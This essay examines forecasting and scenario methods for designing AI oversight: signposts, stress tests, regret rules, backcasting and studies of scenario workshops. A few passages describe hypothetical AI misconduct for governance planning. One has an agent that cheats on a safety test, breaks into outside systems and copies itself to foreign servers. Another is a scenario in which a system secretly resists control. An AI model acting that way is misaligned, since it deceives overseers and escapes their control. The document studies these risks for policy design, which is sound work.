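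Good forecasting questions are difficult to write. For *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, imagined worst cases, identified the trends that would have to converge to produce them, and wrote questions with Metaculus. One question is whether the United States or China will put a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, judged by information that is public in 2038. The ten-year wait makes sense because the subject is secret, but the answer may come far too late to warn anyone.

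Forecasters can only show skill through their average score over dozens of questions, because a good score on one could be luck. According to Mint's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, RAND's forecasting system put the chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026 at 20%. Neither outcome would prove this wrong. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the regime survives and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

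Somebody also has to score the forecasts. RAND's own forecasting platform ran from 2024 until it closed in 2026. By then 3,433 people had made forecasts, and RAND had scored 298 of the 409 questions. A team that writes signposts for 2035 should decide who will still be checking them then.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because a single number doesn't show what their own choices would change. A minister who knows only that a treaty has a 9% chance can't tell whether funding verification research would raise it. They recommend conditional questions, which ask for the probability of an outcome if a certain event occurs or the government takes a certain step.

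CFR's question about accidents shows how this would work. Instead of asking how far an accident would shift governance, a pollster could ask for three numbers: the probability of a serious accident by 2029, the probability of a treaty by 2035 if there is one, and the probability of a treaty if there isn't. Writing *T* for the treaty and *A* for the accident,

*P*(*T*) = *P*(*T* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*T* | no *A*) (1 − *P*(*A*))

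If an accident has a 40% chance, and a treaty has a 15% chance after an accident and 5% without one, the treaty's overall probability is 6% + 3% = 9%. An accident would triple the chance of a treaty, but there would probably still be no treaty. A reader of CFR's percentages might easily have assumed that an accident would make a treaty likely.

Conditional forecasts have two drawbacks. If the condition never occurs, nobody can score the forecast. And a high conditional probability doesn't show that the condition causes the outcome. Forecasters might predict high acceptance of oversight in countries that create an inspectorate, simply because governments tend to create one where voters already want it. A minister who read this as advice could set up an inspectorate in a country where voters oppose oversight and find that acceptance stays low.

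### Three signposts for oversight and acceptance

A signpost that forecasters can score needs a deadline, a threshold and a source that settles the answer. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink their slower scenarios if AI automates more than 50% of AI research. That signpost has a threshold, but it would be hard to score until people agree on how to measure the percentage. The three examples below, written for this topic, are meant to avoid that problem.

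| Question | What settles it | What a "yes" would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Will the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model under the AI Act by 31 December 2028? | A published Commission decision; voluntary withdrawals don't count | A regulator is willing to use powers that cost companies and users something |
| Will a treaty that limits frontier AI, binds both the United States and China and includes verification beyond voluntary reporting be in force by 31 December 2030? | The treaty text and both countries' ratification records | The world is moving towards CFR's coherent futures |
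| In June 2028, will at least half of US adults support a federal AI inspectorate whose staff could read a sample of people's chats with AI? | A survey of at least 1,000 adults, with wording that the team fixes now and tests in June 2027 | People accept oversight even when it reduces their own privacy |

The second question adapts CFR's wording, which a treaty among a few small countries could have satisfied. The third would require the team to pay for its own survey, and the team should cancel the question if it can't.

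A "no" on a signpost question can be ambiguous. If the Commission never withdraws a model, it may be timid, or companies may be fixing problems as soon as it threatens to act. Before adopting a signpost, a team should therefore estimate how likely a "yes" is in each of the futures it wants to tell apart.

Suppose the team gives a 30% chance to a future with forceful regulators and 70% to one with weak regulators. It thinks the Commission would order a withdrawal by 2028 with 60% probability in the first and 10% in the second. If the order comes, the probability of the forceful future rises to

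(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

If no order comes by the deadline, the probability falls to 16%. But if the team thought such an order had a 50% chance even under weak regulators, perhaps because a scandal could force them to act, an order would raise the probability only from 30% to 34%. The order would make headlines in either case, but in the second it would hardly help anyone tell which scenario was unfolding.

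## Testing an oversight design against the scenarios

A government usually has to choose an oversight design before any signpost shows which scenario is unfolding. It can prepare with a stress test, also called wind tunnelling, which checks how a policy or institution would perform in each scenario. The team makes a table with designs in rows and scenarios in columns, judges each combination, and looks for designs that do not fail in any scenario.

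### How a stress-test workshop runs

The workshop in the Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* takes about two hours and suits up to 16 people, who split into one group per scenario. Each group imagines that its scenario has come true and spends an hour marking every policy option as robust, redundant or in need of modification. The groups then combine their ratings in one table. Options that work in every scenario can go ahead, and those that work in none need revision. The team can keep the rest as contingency plans or modify them to suit more scenarios.

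*Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (Government Office for Science, 2024) uses the verdict "redundant" in its method, but the accompanying blank grid has "will not work" instead. A team would do better to use both, because they have different implications for an overseer. Voluntary audits may be redundant in a scenario where international inspectors already visit every data centre. A national regulator may not work if all the leading models are foreign.

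People tend to protect the policies they already favour, so the facilitator's worksheet, the Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), includes a reminder not to change a scenario to make a policy work better in it. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also warns of confirmation bias in these exercises. Asking someone who opposes a design to fill in its row would be an easy precaution. The Government Office for Science calls a single workshop "rough and ready" and expects complex policies to need several.

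The Government Office for Science also suggests that policymakers using its AI scenarios ask what they would have to measure to know which future was approaching, how people in other countries would read the scenarios, and whether their own proposal makes one of the scenarios more likely. It suggests they test their plans against three kinds of shock: a policy that fails, a trend that stops, and an event nobody expected. One of its examples is a welcome surprise, universal support for industry safety standards. This could still cause trouble for a national regulator whose rules conflict with the new standards.

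### Adding a policy to a scenario that has none

The office left UK government action out of its scenarios, so a department can insert its own design without first removing another. But the department then has to work out how its design would change the scenario. For example, a good regulator would presumably reduce the AI attacks in Open Frontier, but a group that followed the worksheet's rule too literally would leave the attacks unchanged and miss the regulator's effect.

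The group can avoid this by judging each design twice. It first asks whether the regulator would have the staff, political support and access to foreign models it needs to operate in the scenario as written. Then it writes down what the regulator would change in that scenario, and why.

The omission also makes almost any design look good, because the design is compared with a government that does nothing new about AI until 2030. A test should compare designs with each other and with existing policy. The scenarios still include other governments' actions, and these can favour some designs. In Augmented Growth, allies already share safety standards, so an international agency could get credit for cooperation that was already part of the scenario.

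### A worked example

Suppose a government is choosing between voluntary audits, a national regulator and an international agency. It considers four futures, which combine high or low public support for AI oversight with coordinated or fragmented international rules. The table gives each design an invented score from 0 to 10 in each future, with its regret in brackets. Regret is the gap between a design's score and the best score any design gets in that future.

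| Design | High support, coordinated | High support, fragmented | Low support, coordinated | Low support, fragmented | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary audits | 4 (5) | 5 (3) | 4 (2) | 5 (0) | 5 |
| National regulator | 6 (3) | 8 (0) | 5 (1) | 3 (2) | 3 |
| International agency | 9 (0) | 3 (5) | 6 (0) | 1 (4) | 5 |

If *V*(*d*, *s*) is the score of design *d* in future *s*, its regret is

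*R*(*d*, *s*) = max *V*(·, *s*) − *V*(*d*, *s*)

where the maximum covers all the designs. The minimax regret rule picks the design whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the national regulator, which is never more than 3 points behind the best choice.

The answer changes if the team looks for a design that doesn't fail in any future. With a pass mark of 4, only voluntary audits qualify, although they are the best design in just one future. If the mark is lowered to 3, the regulator qualifies too. A team should therefore set its pass mark before it sees the scores.

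The government would also choose voluntary audits if it simply picked the design with the best worst score. The weakness of this rule, as *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) explains, is that a single disastrous future can settle the choice even if every option does about equally badly in it. The regret rule gives weight to the futures in which the choice makes a difference. In random problems with two equally likely futures and three options, its average cost was only slightly lower, at about 0.329 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.343 for the worst-case rule.

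### How the choice of scenarios can decide the winner

Without the two fragmented futures, the largest regrets are 5 for voluntary audits, 3 for the regulator and 0 for the international agency, so the agency ranks first even though none of the scores has changed. Organisers who exclude fragmented futures because they seem too gloomy to discuss could therefore determine which institution is chosen before anyone has compared the designs.

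Planners like the regret rule partly because it doesn't require probabilities. Anderson and Zachary object that it often replaces arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Rough odds can at least show how much the result depends on that choice. If high and low support are equally likely whether or not rules are coordinated, the agency outscores the regulator on average only if the probability of coordination is above about 64%. Fewer than a fifth of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey expected coherent governance, which is a reason to keep the fragmented futures in the test.

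The problem also arises with real projects. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* examined the management of a large dam in Tanzania and found that the most robust designs differed in important ways depending on which group of climate scenarios was used.

Britain's Department of Health and Social Care tested its policies against only three of the five UK AI scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed AI would be advanced and asked how the health system would deploy and govern it. That assumption is reasonable given the progress since 2023, but the scenarios differ in more than capability. Because the department left out Open Frontier, it didn't test its policies against that scenario's widespread attacks, which hospitals need to withstand. It could have kept the attacks and assumed more capable AI.

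The list of designs can also affect the result. Suppose someone adds covert monitoring by an intelligence agency, which needs neither public support nor foreign help. It scores 9 where support is low and rules are fragmented, but 2, 3 and 2 in the other futures, in the order of the table. Its 9 raises the best score in the last future, which increases the regulator's largest regret to 6 but leaves that of voluntary audits at 5. Covert monitoring loses because its own largest regret is 7, but adding it makes voluntary audits the winner. A company that preferred audits could propose covert monitoring for that reason. Anderson and Zachary show that regret rules are widely vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. A team can check for it by removing each losing design in turn and seeing whether the winner changes.

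When the choice is a quantity, such as how many inspectors to hire, two extreme scenarios determine the result of the regret rule, provided that the cost curves are convex (each further step away from the ideal number costs at least as much as the one before). Zachary (2016) proves this in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, where he studied how Great Britain used the rule to decide how much electricity capacity to buy. Adding scenarios less extreme than those two would not change the result, so a team should check the two extremes most carefully.

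Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise in which planners choose a few core scenarios, add extreme versions of each, and state only that the extremes are less likely. Robust Decision Making also reduces the dependence on a few scenarios, by using computers to test strategies over a very large number of plausible futures (Lempert, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, 2019). Analysts can then look for the conditions under which a strategy fails. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends this approach for AI. However, it would need a model of how an overseer performs under each set of conditions, and there is little evidence for such a model. If analysts invent the performance scores, computing thousands of futures will not make those scores more accurate.

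### Where university rules stop giving an answer

A stress test can look for the point at which existing rules stop working, rather than score designs. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) applied this approach to 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia. Its 15 scenarios were grouped into five families, each with three levels: AI helps a person, carries out a delegated task, and acts on its own with little review. In one family, AI first helps a student follow a lecture, then attends in the student's place, and finally represents the student in an appeal.

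Poudyal screened the scenarios on eight criteria, including evidence, plausibility and relevance to higher education. Each criterion was worth up to 2 points, and to pass, a scenario needed at least 12 of the 16 points and no zeros. All 15 scenarios scored 15 or 16. Since Poudyal both wrote and scored them, the screen doesn't show that other people would find them plausible.

Testing every scenario at every university gave 75 cases. A case passed if the documents contained a complete rule for it, or if they named someone who could decide it by stated criteria, through a procedure that allowed review or appeal. Good safeguards could not make up for a missing decision-maker. The table shows how many of the five universities passed:

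| Family | AI helps | AI has a delegated task | AI acts on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Representing a student | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group work | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Research | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Systems that remember students | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Rules mostly failed when AI moved from helping someone to acting for them. Rules on assessment did better, probably because universities had already written rules about work that students hand in but didn't produce. Of the 55 failed cases, 50 had an "authority gap", in which the documents named a responsible role but gave it too little guidance on how to decide, so naming a committee would not have fixed them.

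The total of 55 failures depends on a strict standard. In 30 cases the authority gap was the only serious failure, so a more lenient standard could have changed many results. Poudyal coded alone and saw only public documents, while universities may have internal procedures or staff who improvise well. The decline from 16 passes to 4 and then to none is more informative than the total, although documents written for existing tools were likely to do worst on the most futuristic cases.

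The method would suit AI oversight because it tests written rules without requiring anyone to guess a score. A team could start with an AI agent that cheats in a safety test, then have it break into another company's systems, and finally copy itself to rented computers abroad. At each level, the team would ask who decides, by what criteria, and how an affected company can challenge the decision. The EU's AI Act might reach its breakpoint at the break-in, given the dispute over whether the Act covers accidents during testing.

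### Worlds and capabilities

An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that governments should identify capabilities useful in many crises. It criticises *AI Scenarios 2030* for exploring possible worlds instead of the capabilities a government would need in them. The Take-Off scenario, for instance, describes an AI system that secretly resists control, but not who in government would detect it, who could order a data centre to shut it down, or under which law.

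The criticism is accurate, though the Government Office for Science expected departments to add such details themselves. Mengesha and colleagues also accept that exploring possible worlds may be a necessary step towards studying particular failures.

They built their own scenarios for four dangers: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks. For each danger, they combined three yes-or-no drivers, which gave eight combinations. They asked whether a capability would be relevant in each scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated its effectiveness and its harmful side effects on three-point scales.

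A government can use different rules to rank capabilities from the same ratings. It might favour those that help in many futures without doing much harm, those that could decide the outcome of a crisis, or those that are irreplaceable in the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. When only decisive capabilities counted, containing AI systems already in use ranked first, and mobilising institutions was rated decisive in only 4% of scenarios. If the agreement among most rules held up, a government could start on coordination, for example by choosing a lead agency for each type of crisis, before settling how much risk it would accept.

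The rankings are only illustrative, because the team rated just 13 of its 65 capabilities and no more than two people rated each one. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 irreplaceable. An overseer with most of the powers it needs could therefore still fail, and an average score would hide this.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that giving every scenario equal weight still favours whichever type of event appears most often in the set. The US government derived a list of emergency capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, and because 12 of them involved terrorism, the list favoured responses to terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues' own scenarios fit Take-Off much better than Slow Burn, so their results may exaggerate the need for emergency powers if AI progress slows.

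### Working back from a preferred future

Stress testing takes the future as given, whereas backcasting starts from a future the team wants and works back to the steps that would lead there. The Government Office for Science has participants list the differences between that future and the present, then place the events that must happen on a timeline. They score each critical event as wholly, partly or not at all within their control. For events they control, they identify barriers, likely losers and immediate steps. For the others, they ask who is in control and how to influence those people.

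Suppose the British government wants international inspectors to be visiting data centres by 2035, with public support in every member country. Planners working backwards from that goal would find that inspections need trained staff and a legal right of entry. Both require a treaty, and a treaty requires countries to agree on what to inspect. Britain can train inspectors and pass its own access law. It has some influence over the treaty's terms but can't make the United States or China sign. The exercise would show that much of the plan depends on persuading other governments, so diplomats may matter as much as engineers.

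Working backwards from a target date can also show that the date is unrealistic. The International Atomic Energy Agency took more than a decade to settle its model agreement on inspections, so anyone working back from 2030 would have to explain how AI inspections could be set up several times faster. In a quick version of the exercise, one group works forwards from the present while another works backwards, and neither sees the other's timeline until the end. Large differences between the timelines would reveal steps that the planners had skipped.

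Backcasting requires an institution to agree on a goal, which the CEPS participants did not get to choose. It also needs someone responsible for each step and funding that continues after a change of government. Its main weakness is that it tends to produce a single route, which may fail if one critical event doesn't happen. A team can test that route against the other scenarios before committing to it.

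### Rules that tighten when a signpost is reached

A government can plan to change its design if circumstances change. DPMC notes that wind tunnelling can identify events that should trigger a policy change, so a cell marked "modify" can become an instruction to change the design when such an event occurs. In the worked example, the government could start with a national regulator and hand its work to an international agency if countries coordinated their rules. If switching lowered the score by one point, this plan would score 8, 8, 5 and 3, and its largest regret would fall from 3 to 2. But the government would have to notice the coordination in time and be willing to give up control.

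*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes adaptive rules for public bodies that use or regulate AI. Officials agree in advance that certain capabilities, patterns of incidents or signs of misuse will automatically trigger stricter controls, such as independent review or suspension. For example, if AI agents broke into outside systems twice within a year, developers might need permission before testing agents with internet access. Such a rule lets a government avoid strict controls while the danger is speculative, without negotiating new ones during a crisis.

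The institution needs people to monitor AI capabilities and incidents, and Xavier wants it to review its rules every three or six months. Senior officials have to approve the thresholds and pay for the monitoring. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) adds that regulators need the authority to change rules in response to what they observe, and should judge results across the whole system instead of compliance with procedures. The universities' authority gaps suggest that the rule must also specify who decides whether the threshold has been reached, and on what evidence. Xavier synthesized the framework from other work, and nobody has tested whether it produces better decisions.

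AI companies already have voluntary rules of this type, in which a dangerous capability triggers extra safety measures. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that companies will bear the cost alone. Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking verifiable measures. A government could apply one threshold to every developer, but only if it could check whether a model had crossed that threshold.

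A trigger based on reported incidents gives companies a reason to hide them. The regulator would need other sources of information, such as whistleblowers and the firms whose systems an AI agent had entered. It would also need penalties for concealment that cost companies more than complying with the stricter rule. Automatic tightening may also lose public support after a false alarm, especially if it delays products that people use. The government should therefore decide in advance when the controls will loosen again, for example after a year without a serious incident.

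## What experiments and look-backs show about scenario workshops

Researchers have rarely tested whether scenario exercises improve people's judgement, though governments that stress-test policies against scenarios assume they do. According to *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*, the literature is full of success stories, which are weak evidence because they don't show where a method fails or why it works. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgement, all with students.

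### Confidence and bias

A planner who is too sure of one future will neglect the others, so two of the three experiments measured confidence. Schoemaker (1993, *Multiple scenario development*) had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margin or market share and put a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. He suggested that scenarios counteract overconfidence through the conjunction fallacy, because detailed stories make people take more futures seriously. This is risky because the experts in Tetlock's experiments ended up with probabilities that totalled more than 100%. Schoemaker also had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges because they had spent longer on the question.

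Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did use a control group and found the opposite. Phadnis and colleagues report that the study asked psychology undergraduates to forecast such things as world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had read none. The results may differ because the MBA students knew more about their subject. If so, specialists and ordinary citizens might react in opposite ways to the same AI scenarios.

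Seeing several scenarios can also distort how people judge each one. In the two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people forecast product demand and a stock market index on the assumption that a best or worst case had come true. Those who had also seen the opposite case gave more extreme forecasts, although seeing it should logically have made no difference. A team scoring a regulator in the UK's Take-Off scenario might mark it down just because they had recently read the Augmented Growth scenario.

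Meissner and Wulf (2013) report the most favourable result for scenarios in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, which tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional strategic planning tools. Comparing it with other tools is a strength of the study, because almost any structured exercise might be better than none. The framing result is more convincing than the one on decision quality. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people may think well of a decision because they worked hard on it.

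None of these experiments was about public policy. The 2025 experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues on the word "surprising" wasn't either, and it measured how far people stretched their imagination, not whether they then made better choices.

### Advice on real investments

Phadnis and colleagues came closer to public policy with workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States. Company executives, government planners and other experts advised on infrastructure for the next 30 years. A few days before the first two workshops, experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping a similar mix of organisations in every group. The groups spent the morning on their own scenarios and compared results after lunch. At the federal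 agency, experts instead chose between more and less flexible ways of investing.

| Workshop | Measure | Before | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| State department | Recommendations in favour of investing | 80% | 73% |
| State department | Answers given with the highest confidence | 46% | 46% |
| Port | Average confidence | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Federal agency | Choices of the least flexible strategy | 65% | 50% |
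| Federal agency | Choices of the second most flexible strategy | 12% | 23% |

Overall confidence hardly changed because some experts became more confident and others less. This result matches neither of the student experiments. The experts changed their advice, their confidence or both in 55% of cases at the state department and 69% at the port.

Which way experts changed their judgements depended partly on their scenario. At the port, the researchers looked at judgements that had changed by the end of the morning, when each expert had worked with only one scenario. If the group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable to that investment, compared with 47% of changes overall. If the group had found it wasteful, 69% were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Random assignment to a scenario therefore influenced experts' advice on a 30-year investment.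 The same could easily happen in an AI stress test that gives each group one scenario. Organisers should ask for final recommendations only after the groups have compared all the scenarios.

Without a control group, nobody knows how many answers would have changed anyway. People often answer the same question differently the second time. The port also used a finer confidence scale than the state department, which made small changes easier to detect. Inconsistency alone would not explain why the changes matched the scenarios. But the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, so some may just have wanted to stay consistent with how they had voted an hour earlier.

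The workshop had the least effect on the people who were most certain at the start. At the port, experts who began completely certain changed 37% of their judgements during the morning, about half the overall rate of 71%. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because someone who is already completely certain can't become more certain.

The move towards flexibility is the most relevant result for institutional design. The least flexible strategy committed money to specific projects, while the most flexible set money aside for a type of infrastructure. A comparably flexible choice in AI oversight would be to give a regulator a general budget and let it decide later whether to hire auditors or build test facilities. But only 27 people made all 351 choices, and the statistical test treated those choices as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks. Flexibility also has a drawback, because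 a later government can divert an uncommitted budget more easily.

These workshops involved real public decisions, but the experts were not accountable for their advice, and each group met only once. The study also can't show whether the advice was good. Phadnis and colleagues argue that an investment's success or failure is not a fair test of the method, because too many other things affect the outcome.

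### A workshop that met resistance

Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, describe a largely unsuccessful intervention they ran with nine senior managers at a company they call Beta Co. The company's strategy was failing, and new technology threatened its main product. One manager said that without change, "in 10 years from now we won't be here". But change also looked dangerous, and another manager described the team as "talented amateurs" in the businesses it might enter.

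Hodgkinson and Wright explain the failure with a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. In this theory, people look carefully for a better option if they think one exists and they have time to find it. If every option looks threatening and they see no way out, they protect themselves by avoiding the decision. In *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues quote pre-workshop interviews in which Beta's managers were already avoiding the decision. Some passed responsibility to the board. Others saw "no real rush to adapt" or exaggerated the strengths of the existing business. One called diversification "crucial now" but thought the company would probably still be fine in ten years without it.

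Scenarios can make this worse because they focus attention on futures in which the current strategy fails. Wright and colleagues argue that if the exercise doesn't also produce an acceptable alternative, the stress returns and people become more attached to the current strategy. Hodgkinson and Wright add that Beta's chief executive intensified the defensiveness. *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, by O'Keefe and Wright, describes a second failed case, in which the chief executive's ambitions prevailed despite strong pressure to rethink a fragile strategy.

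George Wright co-wrote all three papers, and he and his colleagues interpreted the interviews after they knew how the workshops had ended. Remarks that sound defensive in hindsight might have seemed cautious at the time. They propose using such interviews to predict whether an organisation is ready for scenarios, but they compare only Beta and one successful case, and two cases are too few to test the idea. A better test would have people who don't know the outcomes classify interviews from many organisations.

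An AI regulator could find itself in Beta's position if its powers are too weak for the latest systems and every reform would bring it into conflict with ministers or companies. If its leaders then spend a day discussing five scenarios in which they fail, they may conclude that parliament should solve the problem. Organisers could reduce this risk by interviewing the leaders first and bringing at least one workable reform to the meeting.

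### The UK scenarios after three years

The UK Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Its 2026 edition is a rare look at how well earlier scenarios have held up, although the office is judging its own work.

The drivers held up well. The Government Office for Science kept all five, made job losses a separate driver, and moved constraints such as shortages of computing power from the access driver to the capability driver. But the original five combined 27 narrower uncertainties and covered most of what anyone might ask about AI, so it would have been surprising if any had become irrelevant by 2026.

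The stories needed much more work:

| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | More useful AI; access rises from 1 to 3 (2 in the office's list of changes) |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | More economic benefits; capability falls from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | General AI replaces narrow systems; adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
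| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Absorbs Unpredictable Advanced AI; safety falls from 4 to 1 |
| None | Augmented Growth | New, to balance risks with opportunities |

The clearest miss was at the low end of the capability axis. In 2023 the Government Office for Science thought AI in 2030 might still be limited to "call and response" under human oversight. This was reasonable at the time. The office's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) noted that AutoGPT, an early AI agent, often got stuck in a loop. By 2026 the office described AI systems as highly autonomous and better than experts in some fields. It cites the evaluation group METR, which found that the longest software tasks leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The AI Disappoints scenario, which had the lowest capability score, was therefore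 out of date about four years before 2030.

The office responded by raising the whole scale, so Open Frontier's drop from 3 to 1 doesn't mean the office now expects less of AI. The new scale already needs the same scrutiny, because its lowest score assumes that AI in 2030 can't drive scientific breakthroughs by itself.

Not every revision was a response to events. Knife's Edge described a system that might be impossible to evaluate across all its uses, yet the scenario originally scored 4 out of 5 for safety. The office says the new score of 1 reflects the scenario's themes more accurately, which suggests that the old score never fitted the scenario.

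The 2023 edition also listed four developments expected in most futures: leading models would improve, a few companies would stay ahead, existing harms would grow and more services would include AI. These were effectively forecasts, though fairly safe ones, and the evidence in the 2026 edition broadly supports all four.

The full report is dated January 2024 but came out on 28 April 2025, 17 months after the summit. About a fifth of the time between the summit and the end of 2030 had passed by then. *Future risks of frontier AI* had already presented five scenarios in October 2023, which limited the harm from the delay, but outsiders had to wait for the full stories, the evidence and the public's reactions. Meanwhile, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that cost far less to train than Western ones, and US policy had turned from safety towards growth. Readers in 2025 therefore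 received an account of current AI that was more than a year old. They also had less time to find mistakes such as the safety score.

It is harder to say whether the delay harmed any policy. The 2023 edition recommended stronger international collaboration as a "low regret" choice, one that would help in any of its futures. In early 2025, while the report was still unpublished, Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the joint principles of that year's global AI summit. Publishing the report earlier might have made that decision more awkward, but ministers could have read it internally and had other reasons for refusing.

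### A workshop on AI governance in 2017

Few organisers record their expectations before a scenario workshop, but Miles Brundage did so before he ran an 11-person workshop in Oxford in June 2017, which he describes in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, 2019). He predicted that participants would become less confident about the futures they expected and more worried about misuse of AI, and that they would produce more policy ideas than people who worked with formal models.

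Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 58.75 before the workshop and 58.59 afterwards, though the group was too small to rule out a modest effect. Brundage found no significant change in concern about misuse either. He couldn't test the third prediction because the modelling exercise did not use the same questions. One participant gained "a better appreciation for China", and two said they had broadened their focus. Another had learned something but wasn't sure it affected their views.

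Brundage also checked whether two influential documents on AI policy had covered what the workshop discussed. Neither used the word "terrorist", and neither explored proposals such as a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modelled on the European physics centre. He took this as a sign that scenarios can reveal gaps in existing plans. But he had co-chaired a workshop on malicious uses of AI four months earlier, so he was probably already thinking about such uses, and an ordinary discussion might have found the same gaps.

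One axis of the group's matrix ran from competition to cooperation, and the other measured how far governments treated AI as a security matter. Participants spent so long discussing the axes that they had little time to write the stories. Nine years later, the world resembles both competitive futures. Companies sell AI as a service, as in "The Market for AI", while governments restrict chip exports and buy AI for their armed forces, as in the unnamed future that combined competition with a strong focus on security. The cooperative future with a CERN for AI and falling global conflict looks least like what has happened.

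The security axis fits later events less well. Brundage's description of its high end included both export controls and the classification of much AI research. Governments did restrict chips, but companies, especially Chinese ones, released powerful models that anyone could download. The group's competitive, high-security future had "less rogue actors" because governments would treat any basement project as a threat. Downloadable models weaken that assumption. Putting chips and research on one axis made it harder to imagine governments controlling one and not the other.

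### Why scenarios are hard to score

A look-back like this one is too forgiving, because a varied set of scenarios nearly always contains something that came true. Suppose a team writes five scenarios with ten claims in each, and every claim independently has a 20% chance. The probability that a given scenario gets at least three claims right is about 32%. The probability that at least one of the five does so is

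1 − (1 − 0.32)⁵ ≈ 86%

Someone who picks the best scenario afterwards will usually find a few predictions that look impressive, even if the writers had no special insight. That person can also choose which events to compare it with. Abdelwahed and colleagues had a related problem when they tested their program on wars whose outcomes they already knew.

Organisers also run each exercise only once, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the method and how much from who attended. A different 11 people meeting in Oxford might have chosen different axes. The UK's second edition doesn't help separate the effect of the method from that of the participants, because the same office revised its own earlier work.

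Publishing a scenario can also change what happens. If a government reads a scenario about an AI accident and prevents the accident, the scenario will look wrong even though it was useful. A scenario about an arms race might lead a country to start one.

### Fairer tests

Running several panels in parallel would show how much a workshop's results depend on who takes part. An organiser could recruit 60 experts, divide them at random into six panels, and give each panel the same question, evidence and time. If each panel picked two drivers from the same list of ten, any two panels choosing at random would share at least one driver 38% of the time. Real panels should agree much more often. If they don't, a government has little reason to base policy on one panel's choice. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, since experts often share blind spots.

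Three of the six panels could discuss the same evidence without scenarios, to test whether scenarios help. All six would then recommend an AI oversight design and list the conditions under which it would fail. Reviewers would judge the answers without knowing which panels had used scenarios. This would avoid the two main weaknesses of the earlier studies, which lacked control groups and had participants rate their own decisions.

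Scenario writers should also say before publication what would count as a miss, and fix the measures and date for judging it. The UK's 2026 set, for example, leaves out a 2030 with very advanced AI but low adoption, so that outcome would be a miss. A miss would show which assumption to reconsider, without making the whole set useless.

Hindsight would bias the evaluation less if people who had not read the scenarios chose the events to check them against. At the end of 2030, they could list the 20 developments that had mattered most for AI oversight. Judges would count how many of these the workshop scenarios had described, and do the same for a cheaper alternative, such as five scenarios that one analyst wrote in a day. They would also have to count the claims that did not come true, because otherwise a longer report could score higher just by making more claims. If the workshop scenarios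 did no better than the cheaper ones, governments could skip the workshops.

### What better preparation would look like

Defenders of scenarios would object to much of this scoring. They say scenarios are meant to prepare people for several futures, so a scenario can be useful even if it never happens. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* gives the example of the delivery company UPS, whose managers decided to invest in retail locations after considering a scenario of a deregulated, globalised market. The article acknowledges that such evidence is anecdotal. UPS might have invested anyway, and companies that lost money by acting on a scenario have less reason to say so. Phadnis and colleagues mention a study in which firms that used scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but successful firms may simply have more time and money for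 planning.

A workshop could prepare an organisation through someone who took part. Brundage's earlier workshop led to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, and a year later he co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of its language model GPT-2, which noted that people could use the model to spread disinformation. However, he might have raised that danger without the workshop, and the workshop collected expert views on specific dangers without building a scenario matrix.

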